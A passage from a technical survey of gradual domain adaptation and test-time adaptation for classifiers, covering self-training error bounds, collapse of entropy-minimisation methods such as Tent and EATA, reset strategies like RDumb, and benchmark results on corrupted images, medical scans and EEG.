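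The multiplier comes from counting the pseudo-labels that could be wrong. After the shift, an example can be on the wrong side of the old boundary only if it was already on the wrong side or was within a distance ρ of the boundary. Each such example had a loss of at least 1 − ρR before the shift, so their share of the data is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR. This share counts twice because wrong pseudo-labels raise the lowest loss that training can reach, and can add the same amount again when the new model is evaluated on the true labels.

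Suppose ρR is 0.5, so examples move by up to half the margin and the multiplier is 4. Let the source loss be 0.1%, let α\* be no higher than that, and ignore the sampling term. The limit on the loss is then 0.5% after one step, 2.1% after two and 8.5% after three. For T steps, Kumar and colleagues give a simpler but looser formula,

target loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)]^(T+1) × source loss

which gives 4⁴ × 0.1%, or about 26%, after three steps. By the fifth step, even the tighter calculation exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

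Kumar and colleagues construct an example showing that the error can grow exponentially. A few positive examples start on the wrong side of the boundary. A smaller group of positives then moves close to the boundary in one period and crosses it in the next. Retraining does not shift the boundary to keep this group on the correct side, because the examples already mislabelled as negative outnumber the group and hold the boundary in place. Each crossing adds to the mislabelled examples, so the next group can be larger, and the error eventually doubles about every two periods.

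This growth need not occur on easier data. If each class is a round, normally distributed cloud, the steps are small, and unlabelled data are unlimited, an idealised version of the method finds the best classifier in every period. The exponential bound therefore limits the error on even the worst data that satisfy its assumptions, but it is a poor forecast of the error on any particular dataset.

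### A bound that grows by addition

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which each step adds to the loss instead of multiplying it:

target loss ≤ source loss + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between one period's distribution and the next, and n is the number of examples in each period. O and Õ omit constants, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors, so the formula alone does not give a percentage. If each step added at most two percentage points, a source loss of 0.1% could rise to 6.1% after three steps and 20.1% after ten.

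This bound applies to many loss functions and to some neural networks. It assumes that the model's output and the loss change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. Under this assumption, the loss of any fixed classifier differs between two distributions by at most a constant times the distance between them.

But a frozen model is also a fixed classifier. Its loss can rise by at most the same constant times the distance from source to target, and that distance is at most TΔ, the length of the path through the intermediate periods. The additive bound therefore does not show that gradual self-training is better than leaving the model frozen. The evidence that it is better comes from the constructed examples and experiments.

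The bound is more useful for deciding how finely to divide a gradual change. Dividing the same path into more steps leaves TΔ unchanged, but each additional round of pseudo-labelling adds sampling error, so T/√n grows. The last term shrinks because the model sees more data in total. In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the target error first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps. Extra steps can do harm even when the distribution stays the same, since Kumar and colleagues show that a single round of self-training can then double the loss.

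### Yearbook portraits and rotated digits

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the collection of American yearbook portraits that Gandelsman and colleagues later used for test-time training. They trained a network to classify gender on the 2,000 oldest photographs, from 1905 to 1935. They used the next 14,000 photographs, up to 1969, as unlabelled intermediate data and the following 2,000, from 1969 to 1973, as the target.

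A second experiment used handwritten digits. The labelled source images were rotated by up to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60 degrees, with unlabelled images at the angles in between. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not be trained to match the same image across angles.

| Method | Accuracy on later portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
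| Self-training on the target data only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The portrait network was about 98% accurate on other photographs from the source years. Gradual self-training therefore recovered a little over a third of the accuracy that the frozen model had lost. Self-training directly on the target recovered less than two percentage points.

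The last two rows of the table show how much knowing the order helps. Both methods had the same unlabelled images, but the gradual one went through them in order and gained about 5 points more on the portraits and 50 more on the digits. The digits suit the method especially well because they all rotate in the same way, while the hairstyles, clothes and photographic technique in the portraits change less evenly.

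In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues trained a source model without regularisation. They then self-trained copies of it with and without two common forms of regularisation, batch normalisation and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Without them, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits. Replacing hard pseudo-labels with probabilities also lowered accuracy, to 80.1% on the portraits and 44.1% on the digits.

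In ordinary supervised learning, regularisation matters less as the amount of data grows. The theory predicts that it should remain important here, because training on more pseudo-labels need not change a model that has no regularisation. Kumar and colleagues tested this with between 2,000 and 20,000 digits per period. Accuracy stayed near 55% without regularisation and was between 87% and 93% with it.

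### What counts as a smooth change

The theory of Kumar and colleagues requires the shift to be smooth, meaning that every example has to move only a short distance. To measure this, one pairs the examples of one period with examples of the same class from the next, choosing the pairing that makes the longest move as short as possible. The length of that move, ρ, is called the *Wasserstein-infinity distance*. The shift is smooth enough if ρ is less than the margin for both classes.

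A slow change in proportions does not meet this definition. Kumar and colleagues showed this using the same source and target digits but different data in between. In each of 20 periods, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5% accuracy on the target, compared with 33.0% for direct self-training. The data never included digits rotated by 20 or 30 degrees, from which the model could have learned to read the steeper ones.

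The average movement does not distinguish the two sequences. If 5% of the images turn by 55 degrees and the others stay still, the average turn is 2.75 degrees, the same as if every image turned by 2.75 degrees. The additive bound allows for several measures of distance, and with the simplest, the average distance moved, it cannot favour the second sequence over the first. The longest move is 55 degrees in the first sequence and 2.75 in the second, but it is a strict measure, since one rare extreme input can make it large.

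If the detector in a hospital's scanner ages slowly, its images all change a little each month, and gradual self-training may be able to adapt the model. If the hospital instead replaces one of its twenty scanners each month with a very different type, the overall statistics of its scans may change just as steadily, but every scan from a new machine is very different from the old ones. The hospital would then need another remedy, such as labelled scans from the new type.

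### When the intermediate data are missing or out of order

Often nobody has stored the intermediate data, or the change happened too quickly to produce any. One response is to create artificial data between the source and the target. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with the features that a network computes. Its method, GOAT, pairs source features with target features to minimize the total cost of moving one set onto the other. It then places synthetic examples between the paired features and runs gradual self-training through them. If a source feature of 2 is paired with a target feature of 6, for example, the synthetic values might be 3, 4 and 5.

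The data may not have taken the shortest path. In the circle example, the clusters turned 120 degrees anticlockwise. The shortest-distance pairing would match the old red cluster with the new blue one, which is only 60 degrees away in the other direction. Self-training along this synthetic path would take small, easy steps but end with every label wrong. Synthetic data are therefore safest between real intermediate periods that are close enough to make the direction of change clear. He and colleagues report that GOAT improves on ordinary gradual self-training when few intermediate periods are given.

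Newer methods differ in how they construct the path. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, examine methods that estimate where target examples are dense and push source examples towards those regions. A poor estimate can push them where there are few real target examples. Chen and colleagues therefore learn the movement directly from the two sets of examples, and in their demonstration the moved examples ended up closer to the real target. They leave open when the assumptions of gradual adaptation hold in practice. For models that label every pixel of an image, *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) creates intermediate images by editing random patches of source images, which preserves their layout.

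Even with real intermediate data, pseudo-labels contain errors. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, try to limit the damage by replacing the sudden switch between periods with a gradual one. Their method trains on pseudo-labelled batches from two neighbouring periods, with the loss

(1 − w) × loss on the earlier period + w × loss on the later period

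and raises w from 0 to 1 in equal steps. In a test on the portraits with no intermediate periods, this schedule reached 85.3%, compared with 84.7% when w stayed at one half, so the schedule itself added little. The paper names its dependence on good intermediate data as a limitation.

*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowGDA, which learns how features move from each period to the next. FlowGDA also uses the labelled source examples throughout, moving their features along the path and checking that the original classifier still classifies them correctly. The experiments measured how much the number and order of the intermediate periods matter. Besides the portraits, they included Cover Type, a dataset for predicting forest type from 54 measurements of a location. Researchers in this field sort its examples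 by distance from water.

| Intermediate data given to FlowGDA | Accuracy on portraits | Accuracy on Cover Type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 71.6% |
| One period | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| Two periods | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Six periods, in order | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| Six periods, in random order | 81.7% | 70.5% |

A single intermediate period lowered accuracy on Cover Type, so adding a step does not always help. Compared with using no intermediate periods, using six in random order barely improved accuracy on the portraits and reduced it on Cover Type. Swapping only neighbouring periods hurt accuracy less, leaving it at 85.4% on the portraits and 74.0% on Cover Type.

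The portrait result is better than the 83.8% that Kumar and colleagues obtained with plain gradual self-training, but by less than the FlowGDA paper implies. That paper lists gradual self-training at 82.6%, which is the figure from the regularisation test, where the source model was deliberately weaker.

If the order is unknown, it may be possible to estimate it. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) describes one earlier method, IDOL, that arranges unordered data into a sequence, and another, TTL, that selects intermediate data by their difficulty and their closeness to one another. An operator who stores unlabelled inputs with their dates does not need such an estimate.

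## Why long-running adaptation collapses and how it is kept stable

In gradual self-training, errors in one period's pseudo-labels can carry over into the next. A model that updates itself on every batch has the same problem over thousands of updates. In the worst case, it assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes, which is called *collapse*. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse more broadly, as any fall below the accuracy of the frozen model. It reports that, by this definition, most of the adaptation methods tested collapse if they run for long enough, including some designed to prevent collapse.

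### How one class absorbs the others

Suppose a classifier gives each photograph a single score u, which is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat". A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 2 means a probability p of 0.88 for "dog". Adaptation can change only one number, b, which the model adds to every score, much like the shift β in a normalisation layer. A gradient step that lowers the entropy changes b by

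learning rate × sum over the batch of u p(1 − p)

Photographs the model classifies as dogs therefore increase b, and those it classifies as cats decrease it, whether or not the classifications are correct.

Suppose a foggy batch contains two dogs with scores of 2 and two cats with scores of 0.5 and −1, so the frozen model mistakes one cat for a dog. If the learning rate is 1 and every later batch is just like this one, the first three updates have these effects:

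| Updates so far | b | Probability of "dog" for the misclassified cat | Probability of "dog" for the other cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The misclassified cat pushes b up, as the dogs do. Only the other cat pushes b down, and its push weakens as its score approaches zero, so b rises faster with each update. After the third update the model classifies all four animals as dogs, and further updates only make it more confident. Once p is close to 1 for every image, p(1 − p) is close to 0 and so is the entropy gradient, which leaves the model collapsed.

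Errors do not always grow in this way. An image has the largest effect on b when its score is about 1.5 away from zero. If the dogs score 2 and the cats −2, their effects cancel. If b then rises to 0.1 by chance, the cats' scores move closer to −1.5 and their effect outweighs that of the dogs, so the next update lowers b to about 0.08. With scores of 1 and −1, the next update would instead raise b to about 0.14. A severe shift often makes a model less certain, with scores nearer to zero, so errors are more likely to keep growing.

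Experiments with a real network show a similar pattern. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, ran Tent on noisy photographs with a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation. At the middle severity, the model adapted without trouble. At the highest severity, it came to predict the same class for every image, and its gradients grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero. Before the collapse, the classifier increasingly favoured particular classes when given the average of the batch's features, an input on which an unbiased classifier should be undecided.

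### Three conditions that make collapse more likely

Niu and colleagues trace many of Tent's failures to three conditions common in practice: several shifts mixed in one batch, very small batches, and classes that arrive in blocks. All three distort the statistics that batch normalisation computes from each batch. With a batch-normalised ResNet-50, Tent's accuracy fell sharply when batches had fewer than eight images.

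Networks with group or layer normalisation, which do not use batch statistics, were more stable under all three conditions. But the collapse described above happened in one of these networks, so distorted statistics are only part of the explanation.

The order of the classes can cause collapse even without normalisation statistics. In the well-separated example, dogs score 2 and cats score −2. If three batches of four dogs arrive in a row, b rises to 1.85, which raises the cats' scores to −0.15. When mixed batches return, the cats are so close to the boundary that they do little to lower b, and two batches later the model classifies them as dogs. The frozen model would have classified the whole stream correctly in any order.

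### Why lowering entropy helps at first and harms later

The feedback loop explains how errors grow but not why Tent usually improves a model first. In one experiment, most of the early gain remained even without the images that the model already classified correctly. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, removed all such images, 45% of the total, from a set of noisy photographs before adapting a model to the rest. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 points when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the model's ten best guesses, the gain was still 7.9 points.

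One proposed explanation for the collapse is that lowering entropy pulls image features into tighter groups. At first, each group stays near the average training features of its class, so the tighter grouping makes the images easier to classify. After many updates, the groups are still tight but have moved away from the training features, and accuracy falls.

Press and colleagues tracked Tent for 50,000 updates on several sets of corrupted photographs. The grouping became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both before and after accuracy fell below its starting level. Before that point, larger improvements in grouping went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). After it, greater distance from the training features went with larger losses (−0.79). These correlations, computed over 16 broad classes covering about a fifth of the images, support the explanation but don't prove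 that the distance causes the losses.

Operators usually cannot measure this distance, because measuring it requires training data, and entropy is a poor substitute. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran another entropy-based method, DeYO, five times on the same kind of blurred photographs, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was among the least accurate.

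### Forgetting

Collapse is failure on the data the model is currently receiving, whereas forgetting, which EATA's penalty limits, is worse performance on the source data. If a model trained on clear pictures adapts to fog and gets worse on clear pictures, it has forgotten without collapsing, and it may do badly when the fog lifts.

In *continual learning*, a model learns a series of labelled tasks, and "forgetting" means losing the ability to do earlier ones. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that test-time adaptation is different. A continual learner can often store old labelled examples and practise on them again, but an adapting model has no labels and usually no source data. It risks losing the general ability that its developers checked before release.

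One way to measure this loss is to count *negative flips*, inputs that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. If adaptation corrects 20 out of 100 answers and spoils 5 others, accuracy rises by 15 points, but the negative flip rate is 5%. Counting negative flips requires labels, so it can help test a method before release but cannot detect the loss during unlabelled use.

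### Limiting the damage from each update

SAR, which Niu and colleagues first published in 2023, tries to prevent collapse by removing or weakening harmful updates. Images with very large gradients appear to cause much of the harm, and SAR removes some of them with EATA's entropy threshold. A fixed limit on gradient size would not work because typical sizes differ between models and shifts, whereas the range of the entropy depends only on the number of classes.

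For the remaining images, SAR looks for a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes in the parameters barely affect the entropy. It first computes a small displacement of the parameters,

ε = ρ ∇E / ‖∇E‖

where E is the entropy, ∇E its gradient, ‖∇E‖ the length of that gradient, and ρ the chosen distance. This displacement raises the entropy as fast as possible. SAR then computes the gradient at the displaced parameters and applies it to the original ones. If the entropy is 0.2 at the current parameters and 0.9 after the displacement, SAR works on lowering the 0.9. In a flat region, one bad update changes the model's predictions less.

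If the running average of the entropy still becomes abnormally low, SAR restores the original parameters. This reset happened only three times in all the experiments by Niu and colleagues. The 2025 extension, SAR², also stores an average feature for each class and penalises the model if its features become redundant or biased towards one class. SAR² raised the accuracy of the group-normalised ResNet-50 by 21.9% over SAR on a continuous stream with unbalanced classes.

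Other methods handle unbalanced streams with a *balanced memory*, which stores recent images under their pseudo-labels so that the model can train on a similar number from each class. In the example with three batches of dogs, stored cats would have kept pushing b back down. However, inaccurate pseudo-labels make the memory less balanced, because a model that labels most cats as dogs will store those cats in the places reserved for dogs.

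### Averaged and fixed teachers

CoTTA, a method from 2022, takes its training targets from a slowly changing copy of the model. The copy is the *teacher*, and the model that takes gradient steps is the *student*. After each step,

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

An accidental change in the student therefore has little immediate effect on the teacher. CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over altered versions of an image. At every step, it restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values.

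The average delays errors but does not remove them. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) write the teacher after n steps as a weighted sum of the source model and all earlier students. The source model's weight in this sum is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes. Its pseudo-labels get worse, and the next student learns from them and passes its errors back to the teacher.

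Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA's training objective without its other safeguards. The student averaged 27.3% accuracy over one pass through the corruptions of ImageNet-C, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, but only 7.9% over 20 passes. When they kept the teacher fixed at the source model, the student averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. A fixed teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's errors cannot make it worse. The student can do better than its teacher because it learns to give consistent answers for different versions of an image.

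A fixed teacher can limit how well a model adapts. The full CoTTA method, with its averaged teacher, reached 52.8% over the 20 passes, the best result of any method in the comparison. Fixing the teacher lowered this to 35.4%. Yet CoTTA's negative flips increased with each pass, which suggests it might have collapsed on a longer stream. A separate test supports this suspicion, because a slower-moving teacher beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it over 100.

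### Resetting to the source model

RDumb is a much simpler remedy. It uses EATA's entropy loss and filters, drops EATA's penalty for moving away from the source parameters, and restores all the original parameters every 1,000 steps. These resets do little harm because the model adapts quickly. In tests on single corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so the model spends most of each cycle near its best accuracy.

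To test long-term behaviour, Press and colleagues built the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark. Each picture has two corruptions, one of which gradually fades while the other grows. A stream contains 7.5 million pictures. The frozen ResNet-50's accuracy stays nearly constant, which makes it easier to see whether an adapting model is getting worse. The table gives average accuracy for three levels of difficulty.

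| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

RDumb differs from EATA without its penalty only by resetting the model, which raised accuracy on CCC-Medium from 1.1% to 38.9%. EATA's penalty prevented most of the same loss of accuracy, but it also slows adaptation and does not always work. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, EATA was 38.5% accurate, below the frozen model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

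CoTTA's random restoration also returns each weight to its source value about once every 1,000 steps on average, but it restores only a few weights at a time, so the rest of the network still contains accumulated errors. RDumb removes all of these errors at once. This may explain part of the large difference in the table, although the two methods also use different losses and learning rates.

Resetting does not always prevent collapse either. With another transformer, Swin, Press and colleagues measured an accuracy on CCC-Hard of 8.0% for RDumb and 9.3% for the frozen model. Resetting too often also lowers accuracy, because it discards what the model has learned. In the experiment they used to choose the interval, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

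### Whether newer methods do better

Sójka and colleagues compared methods on five long streams. Four were standard test sets repeated 20 times, and the fifth was CCC. Their comparison included PeTTA, a 2024 method that combines a balanced memory with several other safeguards, and AdaContrast, an older teacher-student method that they modified to use a fixed teacher.

| Method | Average accuracy, batches of 64 | Average accuracy, batches of 10 |
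|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% | 16.9% |
| PeTTA | 46.6% | 46.3% |
| SAR | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| AdaContrast with a fixed teacher | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| EATA | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| RDumb | 53.3% | 46.2% |

No method had a better average than plain resetting with batches of 64, but several did with batches of 10, and the best of these was AdaContrast with a fixed teacher. SAR may be better than its results suggest, because it works best with group or layer normalisation and most of these tests used batch-normalised networks.

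Two papers from 2026 keep the reset but change its timing. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets when the entropy of the predictions departs unusually far from its recent average. On streams of a million images from CCC-Medium, this raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%. The gain was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest and only 0.5 points when they changed slowest, which is consistent with a fixed schedule reacting too late to rapid changes. The evidence is limited because the paper tests one network on one level of CCC and because changing the detection threshold shifted accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

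Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, decide when to reset a model by looking for signs of collapse rather than of a shift in the data. They average the class scores over each batch and turn the result into probabilities. If these are concentrated on fewer classes than usual, the method resets part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers when the concentration is stronger. It also pulls important parameters back towards values learned before earlier resets, so that the model keeps some of what it had learned.

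Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the best earlier method on CCC-Hard. This is almost certainly a relative gain, given how low accuracy is on that benchmark, and would raise an accuracy of 10% to about 14%. Their collapse detector could also give false alarms when classes arrive in blocks, because correct predictions on a batch of only dogs look much like the output of a collapsed model. The newer methods can improve on a fixed reset schedule, but the strongest evidence comes from artificial corruptions.

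### Why 256 batches showed no collapse

An August 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha seems to contradict these results. They tested new normalisation statistics, Tent and EATA on 256 consecutive batches from CIFAR-10-C without a reset. The stream went through six severe corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, then repeated the first two, Gaussian noise and motion blur. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when Gaussian noise was repeated, and from 86.5% to 86.7% when motion blur was. The other two methods scored the same both times, but this is weak evidence that EATA is stable, because its filter settings probably left it almost inactive.

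Stream length most likely explains the difference. With one update per batch, Tent made 256 updates, while a CCC stream in batches of 64 involves about 117,000. RDumb would not have reached its first reset after 256 steps. A camera that delivers one batch per minute would deliver 256 batches in just over four hours, but would need 81 days for a full CCC stream.

Sójka and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They used the same dataset and type of network, with the same 56.5% accuracy at the highest severity without adaptation. When they repeated all 15 corruptions 20 times, for a total of about three million images, Tent's accuracy averaged 20.1% with batches of 64. Differences in batch size and learning rate may explain some of the gap between the two results, but a run of 256 batches is too short to rule out collapse.

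The order of the images also matters. The 256-batch stream avoided two of the conditions that Niu and colleagues associate with failure, because each block had only one corruption and the procedure did not sort the images by class. As Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C images more strongly by class, accuracy fell even for the methods with fixed teachers, although these methods held up better than their original versions. A test of a camera that films the same few objects for hours should therefore keep the frames in their original order, since shuffling them would hide this source of collapse.

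## How much adaptation helps, and how to decide when to use it

The 256-batch stream was a side experiment. In their main test, Guha Majumdar and Saha compared a frozen network with three ways of adapting it, for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Each test used 10,000 images in batches of 200 and began with a fresh copy of the source model, so errors could not carry over. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

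| Severity | Frozen model | New normalisation statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain came from the new statistics. At the highest severity, they account for 23.1 of the 24.9 percentage points Tent gained, so the gradient steps added less than two. Tent was ahead on average at every severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha decline to rank the methods because the confidence intervals of the average gains overlap, but those intervals mainly reflect how much the gain differs between corruptions. All methods received the same pictures, so comparing them within each condition is more informative.

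The gain depended heavily on the kind of corruption. Averaged over all severities, Tent gained 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital distortions such as compression, and 5 on weather. The frozen model already performed fairly well on weather, so there was less room to improve.

Tent did worse than the frozen model in 6 of the 75 conditions, and new statistics alone did worse in 7. These conditions were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen model was already about 90% accurate or better. At the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.1 points of accuracy and new statistics alone lost 0.8. In the threshold example, recentring also did harm when the shift was smaller than the error in the estimated average.

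Losses of this size matter if mild conditions are common. If 95% of a camera's pictures resembled the mildest brightness change and 5% resembled the average picture at the highest severity, Tent would lose 1.1 points on most pictures and gain 24.9 on the rest, for an overall gain of less than 0.2 points. The benchmark average of 13.3 points gives equal weight to every condition, but few cameras would encounter every condition equally often.

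The table leaves out EATA because two of its settings limited the gradient steps. One was the cosine limit discussed earlier, and the other was the weight of its penalty. Niu and colleagues had used a weight of 2,000 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10, and Guha Majumdar and Saha used the ImageNet value instead of the CIFAR-10 one.

### Results on natural shifts

Software produced all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on shifts that arose in other ways, using transformers for pictures, sound and text. Its datasets include Camelyon17, in which a model looks for tumours in tissue images that differ in staining, scanner and patients, and CivilComments, in which a model identifies toxic comments. For CivilComments, the measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on its worst group. Comments are grouped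 by the demographic attributes they mention and by whether they are toxic.

| Dataset and measure | Frozen model | T3A | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 62.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% | 80.3% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 55.4% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-V2, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.9% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 41.8% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 48.8% |

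SHOT gained 18 points on the tissue images and lost 41 on the comments. The loss may be because SHOT favors predictions in which all classes are equally common, while toxic comments are usually a minority. On ImageNet-V2, whose pictures look much like ImageNet's, none of the 12 methods compared changed accuracy by more than half a point.

Liu and colleagues' method, TACT, achieved the best result on CivilComments, raising worst-group accuracy to 71.8%. It makes copies of each input with changes that should not affect the label, finds the direction in which the copies' features vary most, and removes that direction from the features. For CivilComments, the copies had extra sentences mentioning demographic groups. TACT therefore relies on a person who knows which differences are irrelevant, since unlabelled comments alone do not supply that knowledge.

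Results are somewhat more favourable for medical *segmentation*, in which a model outlines an organ or lesion. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, tested 20 methods on seven kinds of image. They measured the *Dice score*, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The methods fall into four groups, according to whether they change the input, the features or the output, or add knowledge such as typical organ shapes. The last column shows the lowest and highest group average.

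| Images | Frozen model, source data | Frozen model, target data | Adapted models, target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.627–0.641 |
| Liver CT | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.687–0.724 |
| Eye (fundus) | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.898–0.908 |
| Thyroid ultrasound | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.524–0.578 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.793–0.811 |
| Skin | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.840–0.867 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.919–0.931 |

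Three of the four groups of methods averaged below the frozen model on bowel tissue, where that model had lost the least, and two did on skin. Only 6 of the 20 methods raised the score on bowel tissue. Tent lowered it from 0.803 to 0.789 there but raised it from 0.909 to 0.933 on chest X-rays. SFDA-FSM was the best method overall, with an average gain of 0.118. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the picture's broad patterns of light and dark to resemble the source images.

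Gradient methods did worst on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested Tent, SHOT and T3A on four networks pre-trained on large collections of recordings. In one task, the networks identified sleep stages from electrodes in the ear instead of on the scalp. The table shows the change in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on each class, in percentage points.

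| Network | T3A | Tent | SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | +4.8 | −6.4 | −6.5 |
| REVE-Base | +3.7 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| REVE-Large | +2.2 | −1.8 | −6.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

T3A's largest gain was 18.9 points, in detecting epileptic seizures. But balanced accuracy gives rare and common classes equal weight, so it can rise while other measures fall. The F1 score weighted by class frequency fell slightly for REVE-Large on the ear recordings. All three methods made the results worse on a dataset of normal and abnormal recordings.

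The EEG test provides limited evidence about adapting to a change of device. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier on labelled recordings from some patients and tested it on others. The classifier for the ear recordings had therefore already been trained on ear recordings, so the main shift at test time was a change of patients. This may have left little for adaptation to correct.

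### Settings chosen with the test labels

Published gains can be larger than an operator would get, partly because researchers can use test labels to choose a method's settings, such as its learning rate. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the best result on the test labels. If every setting that noticeably changes a model makes it worse, choosing this way leads to the setting that changes the model least. That may be why Tent's score on CivilComments equals the frozen model's to two decimal places. An operator without labels could easily choose a setting that makes the model worse.

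Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much this matters. They ran each method with at least eight combinations of settings and compared several ways of choosing among them. On CIFAR-100-C, where the frozen model was 53.6% accurate, they obtained these results:

| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|---|
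| All test labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 64.4% |
| Labels for 100 random test pictures | 59.2% | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy on source data after adaptation | 59.9% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Most consistent predictions for altered pictures | 59.6% | 58.6% | 38.0% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 63.7% |

Choosing Tent's settings by lowest entropy works very badly, because the settings that lower entropy the most also make the model collapse. Choosing by consistency can fail in the same way, since a model that assigns every picture to one class also gives the same answer for altered copies. Choosing by accuracy on source data worked well here, but the operator may not have labelled source data.

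Across five datasets, only criteria that used some labels, from either the source or the target, were reliable. The choice of criterion also changed how the methods ranked. When Cygert and colleagues used every test label, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth, but Tent did better than EATA under four of the five criteria that used no test labels. MEMO, which restores the source model after each image, varied only between 59.3% and 61.3% on CIFAR-100-C, but it needed much more computation.

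One hundred labels are enough because the operator mainly needs to avoid bad settings. At an accuracy of 60%, an estimate from 100 random pictures has a standard error of about 5 points. The operator therefore can't reliably tell a setting with 59% accuracy from one with 60%, but can almost always tell one with 5% from one with 60%.

### Unlimited time for each batch

In most comparisons, each method gets as long as it needs to process one batch before it receives the next. In the experiments by Sreeram and colleagues, a frozen ResNet-50 took about 39 milliseconds to process 64 images. With new normalisation statistics it took 41 milliseconds, and with Tent it took 97. With CMF, a gradient-based method that was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, it took 160.

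Their framework, Tempora, scores methods under three kinds of time limit. Under the first, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system skips any it cannot process in time:

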